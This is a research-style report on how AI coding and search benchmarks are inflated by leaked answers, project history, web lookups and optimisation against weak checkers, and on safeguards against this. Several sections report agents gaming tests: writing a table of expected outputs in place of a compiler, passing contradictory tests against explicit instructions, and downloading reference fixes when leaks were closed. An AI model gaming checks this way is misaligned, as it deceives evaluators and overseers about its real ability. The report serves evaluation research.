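If the response is a long summary of a contract, for example, the researchers might change a payment deadline from 30 days to 60. They then know that the altered copy is worse than the original, and where, without needing to know whether the rest of the summary is right. Leike considers this method more general than sandwiching, which only works for tasks where there are experts to trust.

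In an earlier experiment, evaluators found more flaws in summaries when they had access to criticisms written by a model. This was true both for summaries with a planted flaw and for ordinary ones written by people and by AI. Leike called the effect subtle. The planted flaws may also have been too easy to find, because the people who wrote them did not always manage to hide them well.

Members of the audience objected that an evaluator might detect the alteration instead of the error. A changed sentence can differ slightly in style from the text around it, and an AI assistant may recognise the sort of mistake an AI system makes when asked for one. Leike agreed that the flaws should resemble natural ones, that this could be difficult, and that nobody yet knew how much it would matter in practice. One remedy would be to include harmless alterations too and see whether evaluators flag them just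 as often.

The larger gap is between planted errors and the genuine ones already in the work. Suppose reviewers find 80% of the planted errors in a set of reports and also point out 8 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 10 in total and the reviewers missed 2. If they are half as easy to find, there were about 20 and the reviewers missed 12. The experiment can't show which case is true, because it measures detection only for errors that somebody thought to insert. It can still show whether reviewers find more of those errors with one kind of help than with another, but it provides much less evidence about mistakes that no person or assistant would recognise, or flaws that a system has deliberately hidden.

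## How do leaked answers raise scores?

Leaked answers let a system pass a task without using the capability the task is meant to test. Besides contamination of the training data, answers can leak during the run through the task's files, the project's history or the web.

The effect on the score depends on how the system would have done without the leak:

inflation = share of tasks affected × (success rate with the leak − success rate without it)

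Suppose the answers to 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks leak, and a system then passes 95% of those 50. The leak adds 1.5 points to the system's overall score if it would have passed 80% of them anyway, and 9 points if it would have passed only 5%.

### Getting a model to recite the answer

The most direct way to look for contamination is to see whether a model can produce text that it could only know from training. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash this way on SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 questioned the models over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their replies. GPT-5 had the task's description, gold patch and tests. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the task, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

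All three models recalled details of some tasks, but some of OpenAI's published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini received only the identifier of the Django task about line breaks in usernames, yet it reproduced details of the bug report and the gold patch, including line numbers. This is hard to explain unless it had trained on them. The leak would barely raise its score on this task, though, because the bug report, which every system is given, contains almost the same correction.

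Claude quoted a comment and four lines of Astropy code word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so Claude could have learned them from an ordinary copy of Astropy from before the fix. GPT-5.2, given part of the description of a Django login bug, produced the two lines that the gold patch adds. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function. They come before the code that looks for the username under another name, so this version would reject some valid logins.

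When a model reproduces a long passage word for word that the prompt did not contain, that is strong evidence that it trained on the text. But a model may have learned how to fix a bug without being able to recite the fix, so failing to reproduce the text is only weak evidence that the model did not train on it. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model recalled, so its probe shows that contamination exists but not how many points it added to scores.

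The same probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But the probe only tests what a model has memorized, so it could not have detected the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro's own files.

Finding answers in public is weaker evidence that a model has seen them than getting the model to recite them. *AgentSeal*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, found 148 instances in which a public pull request shows the code of the hidden tests. It treats these as a risk, not as proof that any model used the tests.

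### Comparing old tasks with new ones

A model can't have memorised a task written after its training ended. Evaluators can therefore check for contamination by comparing its scores on old and new tasks, but a drop points to contamination only if the new tasks are equally hard. To keep the difficulty similar, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k in 2024, with more than a thousand new word problems that resembled GSM8K's in features such as the number of steps in a solution. Several families of models scored noticeably lower on the new problems. Remembering the answers adds little to the score of a model that can already solve school mathematics, and the leading models did about equally well on both sets.

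Recent comparisons show larger drops, but the old and new tasks are less closely matched. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on BrowseComp and on LiveBrowseComp, a newer benchmark for agents that search the web.

| System | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| Glasseeker-9B | 61.6% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 28.0% |
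| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.2% | 51.0% |

Harder questions could explain why every system scores lower on LiveBrowseComp, but they don't easily explain why GPT-5.2 drops by 38 points and Gemini by only 8. Contamination could have affected the two models differently, but their test conditions may also have differed, because Pang and colleagues took both models' scores from earlier reports and ran only the first three systems themselves.

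Training on one style of question might also produce a gap between scores on old and new benchmarks, even if no answers leaked. The researchers' own system, Glasseeker-9B, was trained on artificial questions that, like BrowseComp's, combine several clues to a hidden target. This training raised the starting model's score from 18.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, but only from 17.0% to 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp.

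Coding benchmarks are also hard to compare. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) measured Claude Fable 5 at 79.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and 68.8% on DeepSWE, whose developers wrote its tasks from scratch. GPT-5.5 scored 59.4% on SWE-Bench Pro and 74.5% on DeepSWE. Contamination can't explain why a model does better on the new tasks. SWE-Bench Pro's overly strict tests might, and the two benchmarks also involve different kinds of work.

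Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by changing old questions. Suppose the baker's problem now has 14 trays of 9 rolls, with 70 sold, so the answer is 56. A system that still answers 26 has almost certainly memorised the original. A general drop in accuracy on changed questions is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the new versions may be harder or less clear. A system that does equally well on both versions may still have trained on the originals, but if it learned a method that works for new numbers, it has the ability the question was meant to test. Changing only the wording reveals less, because a system can still recognise the problem and recall its answer.

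Evaluators can check whether a model needs to search for a benchmark's answers by testing it without web access. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp's questions this way, compared with an average of 1.5% for several smaller open models. This result doesn't show whether a model memorised the questions or just knows a lot about subjects such as old television series. The difference hardly matters for BrowseComp, because its score is meant to show that a system can search, and neither requires searching. Pang and colleagues suspect that strong models often guess a candidate and then search only to confirm it.

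### Strict tests reward memory

Memorized information helps a model most when the tests require something the task does not mention. In one Django task in SWE-bench Verified, the tests require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 noted that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. OpenAI takes this as a sign that GPT-5.2 knew Django's public release notes, which list the changes in each version.

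A fair test would accept any design that works, so knowing the parameter's name would give no advantage. Under the strict test, a system that remembers the later version passes where a skilled engineer who has never seen it fails. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would not prevent this leak, because release notes are ordinary documentation and would remain.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, remembering leaked answers to these could have raised its score by at most 6.2 percentage points. The effect would be smaller if the model solved some of them by lucky guesses or sensible inferences from nearby code.

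Gupta and colleagues measured a later model, Claude Opus 5.0, at 96.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so it must have passed at least 65 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit had found seriously flawed. The model may have remembered or inferred details that the tests require, or OpenAI may have been too quick to call some of the tasks nearly impossible, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

Suspiciously good performance can also reveal leaks in forecasting. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tasks with automatic rewards, one of which was betting on past cricket matches. The model's bets won 61.8% of the time, while well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%. The team considers this consistent with the model having learned the results in training, though good judgement or luck could also beat the market.

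### Fixes left in the project's history

SWE-Bench Pro sets each project back to how it was before the fix. But version control tools store a project's history along with its code, and in the public version of the benchmark that history still contained later changes, including the reference solution. An agent could find the fix in the history and copy it.

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect by running models on the 731 public tasks with and without the later history. In both cases, the agents had to repair the same code and had no internet access.

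| Model | Score with later history | Score without it | Drop in points | Tasks passed after opening the exact fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 | 5.33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.47% | 55.90% | 0.57 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 | 0.21% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini could be due to chance. The leak changed the order of the models. Opus 4.6 scored one point higher than GPT-5.2 with the later history and five points lower without it.

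GPT-5.4's score fell by less than the share of tasks on which it had opened the fix, presumably because it could solve some of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6's score fell by more than its corresponding share. The last column counts only the exact change that fixed the bug, but an agent can also learn from later changes that contain or describe the same fix.

In one of the paper's results, Qwen3-Coder Next's score fell by more than 14 points, from 57.75% to 43.39%, which is twice the 6.9 points given in the introduction as the largest effect. Instructions also affect scores. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to consult the project's history before editing, it scored 66.81%, compared with 49.68% when the later history was missing. Developers often read a project's history to understand its code, so an evaluator could give this instruction in good faith and inflate the score by 17 points.

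A comparison of scores with and without a leak has to keep everything else the same, because the software that connects a model to its tools also affects the score. After closing the leaks it knew about, the Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with one such program and 54.7% with another (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). That 4.2-point difference is larger than the leak's effect on GPT-5.4.

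Datacurve, the startup behind DeepSWE, had found the same leak in May 2026. Its audit concluded that copied fixes accounted for about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve found no copying by GPT-5.4, but Gupta and colleagues did. Both findings may be accurate, because Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model, on 30 tasks, and the teams used different software. Datacurve had a commercial interest in showing that a rival benchmark was flawed, and it relied on a model to judge the runs. Gupta and colleagues' paired comparison is better evidence of the leak's size.

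In mid-June, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents. It did so because some models had copied solutions from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A few weeks later, OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro because of faulty tasks, not leaks.

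The switch raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, past Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Leakage doesn't explain the whole change. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests, and a leak can't lower a score. Dropping such a low score would have raised its average whatever was wrong with the test.

### Answers on the web and in feedback

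Agents that can search the web may come across copies of the benchmark or records of earlier agents' attempts. Pang and colleagues looked for such leaks in five search agents' runs on BrowseComp. They counted a run as leaked only if the agent's requests pointed to benchmark material and a model judge confirmed that the page closely matched the question. They then blocked known sources of leaks and measured accuracy again.

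| Agent | Leaked runs | Accuracy on those questions | Same, with leaks blocked | Drop in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |

The results fit the formula for inflation. For Agents-A1, the leak affected 11.2% of runs and raised accuracy on those runs by 45.1 points, which raised its overall score by 5.1 points. Apodex-mini reached leaked material more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but gained less, because it could answer most of those questions without the leak.

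The five agents kept the same order after the correction. But the stricter rules benefit Pang and colleagues' own system, Glasseeker-9B, whose score of 61.6% is below Agents-A1's original score but above its corrected one. The drops may also understate the effect of leaked answers, since agents could still have found copies on unblocked sites.

Leaks are also common in training environments. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 of their 147 environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, usually in feedback, error messages or extra data attached to a tool's output. Some of these leaks did not give away a solution. For example, one environment listed the names of the hidden tests after each failed attempt. A more serious leak occurred in a collection of 2,698 coding tasks, where 519 tasks still had the finished code stored with the project.

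Agents often turned to another leak after one was closed. After the team removed the later history from one coding environment, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from the web. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest. These agents may have differed from the others in other ways, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the reward came from the downloaded code. In another environment, such downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

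### Exposed, used and credited

In their audit of 2,385 agent runs from 15 benchmarks, Shao and colleagues called a score misleading only if the records showed three things:

1. The evaluation exposed an answer or another shortcut.
2. The agent used it.
3. The checker gave credit for the result.

An agent that copies exposed labels but scores zero gains nothing from them, so its score is not inflated.

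A model judge applied these conditions to the records of each run. On 53 runs that people had labelled, it correctly flagged 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had derived the answer itself. In the other three runs, the agent had recalled the answer without using any tools. The audit left such cases out because the record of a run does not show what a model learned in training.

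The highest rate was on Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, where the judge flagged 331 of the 494 passing runs, or 67.0%. The flagged runs made up about 34% of the two models' 960 attempts. The agents had mostly found the paper that a problem came from and copied its solution. AutoLab came next, with 24 of 36 runs flagged for several kinds of shortcut.

Neither figure measures how common the problem is in general. Frontier Science supplied 77% of the flagged runs in the audit, while the judge flagged none on five other benchmarks. For another five, including SWE-bench Verified, the team had selected runs that already looked suspicious, so the 21.7% it found there would overstate the rate among ordinary runs.

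Shao and colleagues measure inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. They could calculate this for only five cases, and the results ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission because of a fault in the checker, not a leaked answer. The smallest came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403.

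These figures cover only the affected runs, so they are not comparable with the 6.87 points that Opus 4.6 lost across the whole of SWE-Bench Pro. The Frontier Science comparison is also weaker evidence than a rerun without access to the paper would be. Agents that failed to find or copy the paper may have scored lower for other reasons, in which case copying it raised scores by less than 0.447.

### When is looking up the answer legitimate?

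VentureBeat notes that copying a fix from the project history could count as cheating or as resourcefulness. Programmers often look things up. If a company runs an old version of Django and a newer one already fixes its bug, finding and copying that fix is good work and saves time. A scientist who finds a paper that already answers the question has also done well.

This defence depends on the answer being available in the real job. A developer who receives a new bug report can't read next month's changes to the project, and SWE-Bench Pro's agents could do so only because the benchmark had turned an old bug into a new task. Using a page that lists BrowseComp's questions and answers is even harder to defend. The page exists only because the benchmark does, so someone trying to identify a half-remembered television series in real life would have no such page to consult.

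Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* distinguishes between getting the answer from the web and getting the knowledge needed to work it out. On one coding benchmark, agents have internet access but score zero if they look up the original project's solution. On another, agents may install software and read documentation, but not fetch the reference solution or expected outputs. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its score.

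It is not always clear whether a source is legitimate documentation or a leaked answer. Django's release notes are documentation, but for the "edit_only" task they also contain the one detail needed to pass the tests. The rules exempt tasks that involve reproducing or measuring something public, where reading it may be the intended work. Evaluators can apply such rules consistently only if the task instructions specify what an agent may consult.

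Scoring a leaked run as zero is a reasonable penalty, but it doesn't estimate what the agent could have done without the leak. If Pang and colleagues had counted every leaked run by Agents-A1 as a failure, its score would have fallen from 63.4% to about 53%. When they blocked the leaks, it scored 58.3%, because it still answered nearly half of the questions from the leaked runs correctly.

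## What happens when a system is optimised against its checker?

A checker can be accurate on ordinary submissions but unreliable on submissions selected to pass it or produced by a system trained to pass it. Suppose one in 1,000 wrong programs passes a set of tests, and a task is so hard that only one attempt in 100,000 is correct. A system that makes one attempt will almost certainly fail, which is the right verdict. A system that makes 100,000 attempts and keeps those that pass the same tests will have about 100 wrong programs and one correct one. If it submits one of these at random, the submission will pass but will almost certainly be wrong.

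Optimisation against a checker takes several forms. A system can make many attempts and keep one that passes. Developers can train it on the checker's verdicts, which makes it more likely to produce whatever passed. They can also adjust its instructions, tools or design, and keep the changes that raise its score on a public benchmark. A system that tampers with the checker can make the verdict meaningless.

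### Keeping an attempt that passes

Suppose 20% of a system's attempts are correct, and the checker passes all of these and 15% of the wrong ones. Correct attempts that pass are then 20% of all attempts, and wrong attempts that pass are 12%. In total, 32% of attempts pass, and 62.5% of those are correct.

If the system can try each task up to n times and submits the first attempt that passes, its chance of passing a task is 1 − 0.68ⁿ.

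| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a pass | Tasks with a correct accepted answer | Tasks with a wrong accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 42.8% | 25.7% |
| 10 | 97.9% | 61.2% | 36.7% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The system solves three times as many tasks with ten attempts as with one. But if evaluators score it with the same checker, its score is 12 points too high with one attempt and almost 37 points too high with ten. An accepted answer is correct 62.5% of the time however many attempts the system makes, because the checker's output is the same for correct and incorrect answers that pass. A system that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt would solve more tasks than this one could with any number of attempts.

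The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the checker never rejects a correct one, and that every task has the same rates. The second assumption matters little here: if the checker rejected 10% of correct attempts, 60% of accepted answers would be correct instead of 62.5%. The third matters much more. Suppose the system gets 40% of attempts right on half the tasks and none right on the other half. The averages are the same as before, and with one attempt per task, 62.5% of accepted answers are still correct, but with ten attempts, only 45% are. The system soon passes the easier tasks, and most of the later passes are wrong answers to tasks it can't solve.

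*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found this pattern in real programs. The study used HumanEval's original tests to select programs and the much larger EvalPlus set to judge them. Tasks tended to be either easy or very hard for a given model, and the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. The study then gave each accepted program 1 point if it was correct and −4 points if it was wrong. For all four models in this comparison, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even with no penalty for making more. If every task had the same rates of correct and wrongly accepted programs, each accepted program would have the same expected score, so it would be best to make either as many attempts as possible or none.

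The best number of attempts varies widely by model and by how much harm a mistake does. For the Code Llama models, the share of wrong programs grew slowly as attempts increased, so many more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

### What researchers learned from program repair

Software engineers ran into this problem before language models wrote much code. Automated program repair tools take a faulty program, try many changes and keep one that passes the tests. GenProg is one of the best-known tools, and its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

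Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches from GenProg, an automatic program repair system, and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs it was tested on. For 37 of the 55 bugs it had supposedly fixed, no reported patch produced the right output even on the tests' own inputs. Some tests had checked only that the program finished without signalling an error. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did give the right outputs on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. If a rarely tested feature causes a crash, removing the feature stops the crash and the tests still pass.

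The team then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two.

When Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. One explanation is that the changes GenProg could make rarely included a correct fix. When no correct fix is available, any patch that passes is wrong, and better tests can only lead to its rejection.

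Wu and colleagues describe a study by Long and Rinard of two later tools, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Giving a tool more changes to try could also lead it to find fewer correct repairs, because it might come across a wrong patch that passed and stop there.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and a similar repair tool on 998 faulty programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor had written one from the requirements, and the researchers generated the other mostly automatically from a reference solution. The tools repaired the programs using only the instructor's tests, and the researchers used the other set to check the patches. The median patch that passed all the instructor's tests passed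 only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches did worse when the tools had fewer tests to work with. If a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to make it worse than better.

The students' fixes overfitted about as much as the tools' did, even though the students saw only how many of the instructor's tests they passed. Hiding the tests is therefore not enough to prevent overfitting, especially if a system can get its score repeatedly. Shao and colleagues cite reports from the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, that agents reconstructed hidden targets from repeated feedback.

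### Tuning to a public benchmark

Developers get the same kind of feedback whenever they test a new version of a system on a benchmark. Suppose they build 20 versions, each of which would solve 60% of tasks in the long run, and test them all on the same 500 tasks. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best will score about 64% by luck. On 500 new tasks, that version will probably score about 60%. Versions of one system usually succeed on many of the same tasks, so the gain from luck would be smaller, but developers may compare far more than 20 versions.

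Tuning can also fit a system to the checker's faults. The Django login test described earlier accepts a length limit only as a number, so an instruction to store limits as numbers would raise the score without improving the repair. Developers could discover this without seeing the test, by trying the instruction and checking whether the score rises.

A weak checker can misdirect research, as happened in program repair. Qi and colleagues note that several projects spent considerable effort developing and comparing variants of GenProg, yet the resulting patches were no better than Kali's. This shows that researchers could not tell from the published score whether they were making progress. It doesn't show how much of GenProg's score came from tuning, since an early version might have produced just as many wrong patches.

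### SpecBench: visible tests and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to coding agents. Agents had to build 30 programs, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). While working, they could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. The held-out tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test might need all three in one query.

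Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the held-out ones. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the two was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

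Selecting programs by their visible test scores can discard honest work. In one attempt to build a C compiler, the agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search method selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

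Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits like this. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from a joined table.

The team calls the difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", but reward hacking is not its only possible cause. An agent that tries honestly but struggles to combine features will also have a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation as well as it fits overfitting. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a compiler under human supervision, using a different set of tests. That compiler scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on its held-out ones. Nobody had optimised it against SpecBench, so the 14.5-point gap can't come from fitting the visible tests. The gap arose almost entirely because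 the compiler accepted invalid programs, which the tests used to build it had not covered.

A small gap doesn't show that a program works well, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. SpecBench gives good evidence that scores on visible tests can overstate how well a program works, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap comes from optimising against those tests. Comparing agents that see the visible tests with agents that see only the specification would help to isolate the effect of that optimisation.

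Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and in several settings they widened it. An earlier version of the study found a clearer trend on 43 tasks of speeding up code for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of one piece of code, and the held-out score measured the speed of training a whole model with it. The success rate on the visible measure was 26.4 points higher than on the held-out one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. Some of the speedups may have been real but too small to affect the whole training run.

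### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids confusing overfitting with difficulty by using tests that no solution following the instructions could pass. It alters the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In one version, a test expects a wrong result. In the other, two tests expect different results from the same input. The instructions tell agents to follow the written description and to stop and report any test that contradicts it, so an agent that passes has broken its instructions.

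GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had a wrong expected result and 54% of those that had contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Such passes were far less common on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks that had one wrong expected result.

More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, though newer Claude models passed fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SpecBench, the gap was smaller for stronger models. Satisfying contradictory tests and building a database whose features work together both take skill, so a stronger model can pass more impossible tasks and have a smaller gap on SpecBench without being any more or less inclined to take shortcuts.

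The results also depend heavily on the instructions, so they don't measure a fixed tendency of the model. Under a looser prompt, GPT-5 passed 92% of LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, but it passed 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test.

*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of such behaviour, points out that in many of ImpossibleBench's cases the agent had corrected a faulty test. A developer might welcome that correction, although the agent broke an explicit rule to make it. GPT-5's 76% figure also doesn't measure how often its passes on ordinary tasks are shortcuts, because ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution. *EvilGenie* did find some shortcuts on solvable problems, including wrong solutions that also passed the held-out tests.

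All the models in ImpossibleBench are more than a year old. SpecBench tested newer ones, such as Opus 4.6, but neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Does showing the tests help honest work?

Programmers use tests to learn what the software should do, so hiding them can make honest work harder. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced passes on impossible SWE-bench tasks to almost zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores, though agents still took some shortcuts.

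Feedback also had mixed effects. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory, and so impossible, ones. The benefit may outweigh the harm if contradictions are rare. If they affected 5% of tasks, the extra feedback would add about 2.9 points of ordinary passes and 0.25 points of impossible ones. But agents could also see the tests for the ordinary tasks, and the researchers found shortcuts among those passes, so some of the three-point gain may not be legitimate.

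More thorough visible tests do not always help either. Zhao and colleagues showed agents extra tests that combined features, but kept the held-out tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The researchers suggest that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal to do it, and can make things worse when the agent can't do the work. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points.

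### Training on the verdict

Unlike selection, training on the checker's verdicts changes the system and what it produces. This training rewards wrong answers that pass the checker as much as correct ones.

In theory, training against a checker need not increase the share of passing answers that are wrong. One standard method rewards a model for passing and penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour. At the optimum, if two answers to the same task earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as before training. In the earlier example, the system gave five correct answers for every three wrong ones that passed. If every task had these rates, training could raise the pass rate from 32% to nearly 100%, but the ratio would stay at five to three. The system would improve from 20% correct to almost 62.5%, while its pass rate on the same checker would make it look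 nearly perfect.

In practice, developers often use little or no such penalty. A model also uses the same parameters for every task, so a reward on one task affects its answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this effect in a tiny model that multiplied single-digit numbers. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the number of errors in the checker.

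| | Rewarded answers that were wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, a different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, the same wrong answer for every problem | 16.0% | 84.0% |

When only one problem accepts a particular wrong answer, the other 63 train the model not to give it. This opposing training disappears when all 64 problems accept the same wrong answer. In a control experiment where each problem had its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

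Wrong answers' share of the rewarded answers rose from 12.8% to 16.0%, but this could be chance, because one of the ten runs reached 56% and half ended below the starting level. When each training step was somewhat larger, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. With the largest steps, even wrong answers that were accepted on only one problem became more common.

These results suggest why earlier studies disagree. Li and colleagues cite one in which errors in up to 20% of verdicts barely affected training, and others in which systematic errors made it stall or collapse. A checker's average error rate is a poor predictor of the harm to training if that harm depends on whether the model can repeat the same mistake across many tasks. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs removed the same number of checker errors, but the model's accuracy differed by up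 to 38 points between them. Those exact numbers are unlikely to hold for a large language model, but it also shares its parameters between tasks.

### Does the habit spread?

A model that learns to exploit one checker may exploit others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied this with a number game in which researchers could compare the test result with the mathematically correct verdict. They first trained a model on examples that included cheating solutions, about 1% of the total according to Zhao and colleagues. Reinforcement learning then amplified this existing habit, and the cheating carried over to HumanEval's programming exercises.

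The effects may reach beyond tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes 2025 work by Taylor and colleagues, who trained models on a large set of minor exploits. The models then exploited scoring rules in new settings and sometimes showed unrelated harmful behaviour. This shows that the behaviour can spread, but not how often it does, because training directly on exploits encourages them more strongly than ordinary training in which a checker occasionally rewards a wrong answer. The benchmark's own results are closer to ordinary development. According to a summary by Zhao and colleagues, reinforcement learning after the main training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

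Shortcuts can be hard to notice because they may become more common even as the system improves at its task. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that ordinary task feedback can reinforce rule violations, even when the instructions state the rules, while also leading the model to do more genuine work. A higher score on held-out tests would then reflect a real improvement without showing that the system had stopped taking shortcuts.

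## Which safeguards keep a checked score meaningful?

Evaluators can guard against three different threats by looking for faults before they release a benchmark, limiting what a system can reach during a run, and having experts check some of the verdicts afterwards.

| Threat | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is broken | Score the reference solution and an empty submission | Tests that reject other correct solutions |
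| The tests require something the instructions leave out | Have a skilled person attempt the task from the instructions | Solutions that person did not think of |
| Wrong work can pass | Search for wrong solutions that pass | Flaws the search missed |
| The system can reach the answer | Cut it off from answers, later history and the web | Answers memorised in training |
| The checker still makes mistakes | Have experts review a random sample of passes and failures | Sampling error and disputed cases |
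| Readers cannot judge the score | Publish the audit with the score | Tasks that outsiders may not see |

### Faulty tasks and checkers

The easiest safeguard is to submit both the reference solution, which must pass, and an empty submission, which must fail. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 tasks in which an agent has to repair a faulty application while the application keeps receiving requests from simulated users. The paper credits none of the 12 related benchmarks it examined with both checks, though some of their developers may have run the checks without reporting them. The empty submission is worth testing because one benchmark in the audit by Shao and colleagues gave full marks for it.

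*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) adds harder controls. An agent that only claims to have done the work must fail. For example, if the task is to refund a customer, the message "I have issued the refund" should earn no credit unless the records show a refund. A correct answer in another accepted spelling must pass. The checker must also return the same verdict when it runs twice, regardless of the order in which it scores the submissions.

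Scoring the reference solution and an empty submission catches broken checkers but not subtle faults. SWE-bench filtered its tasks with nearly the same check, and the flawed tasks that later audits found had all passed it.

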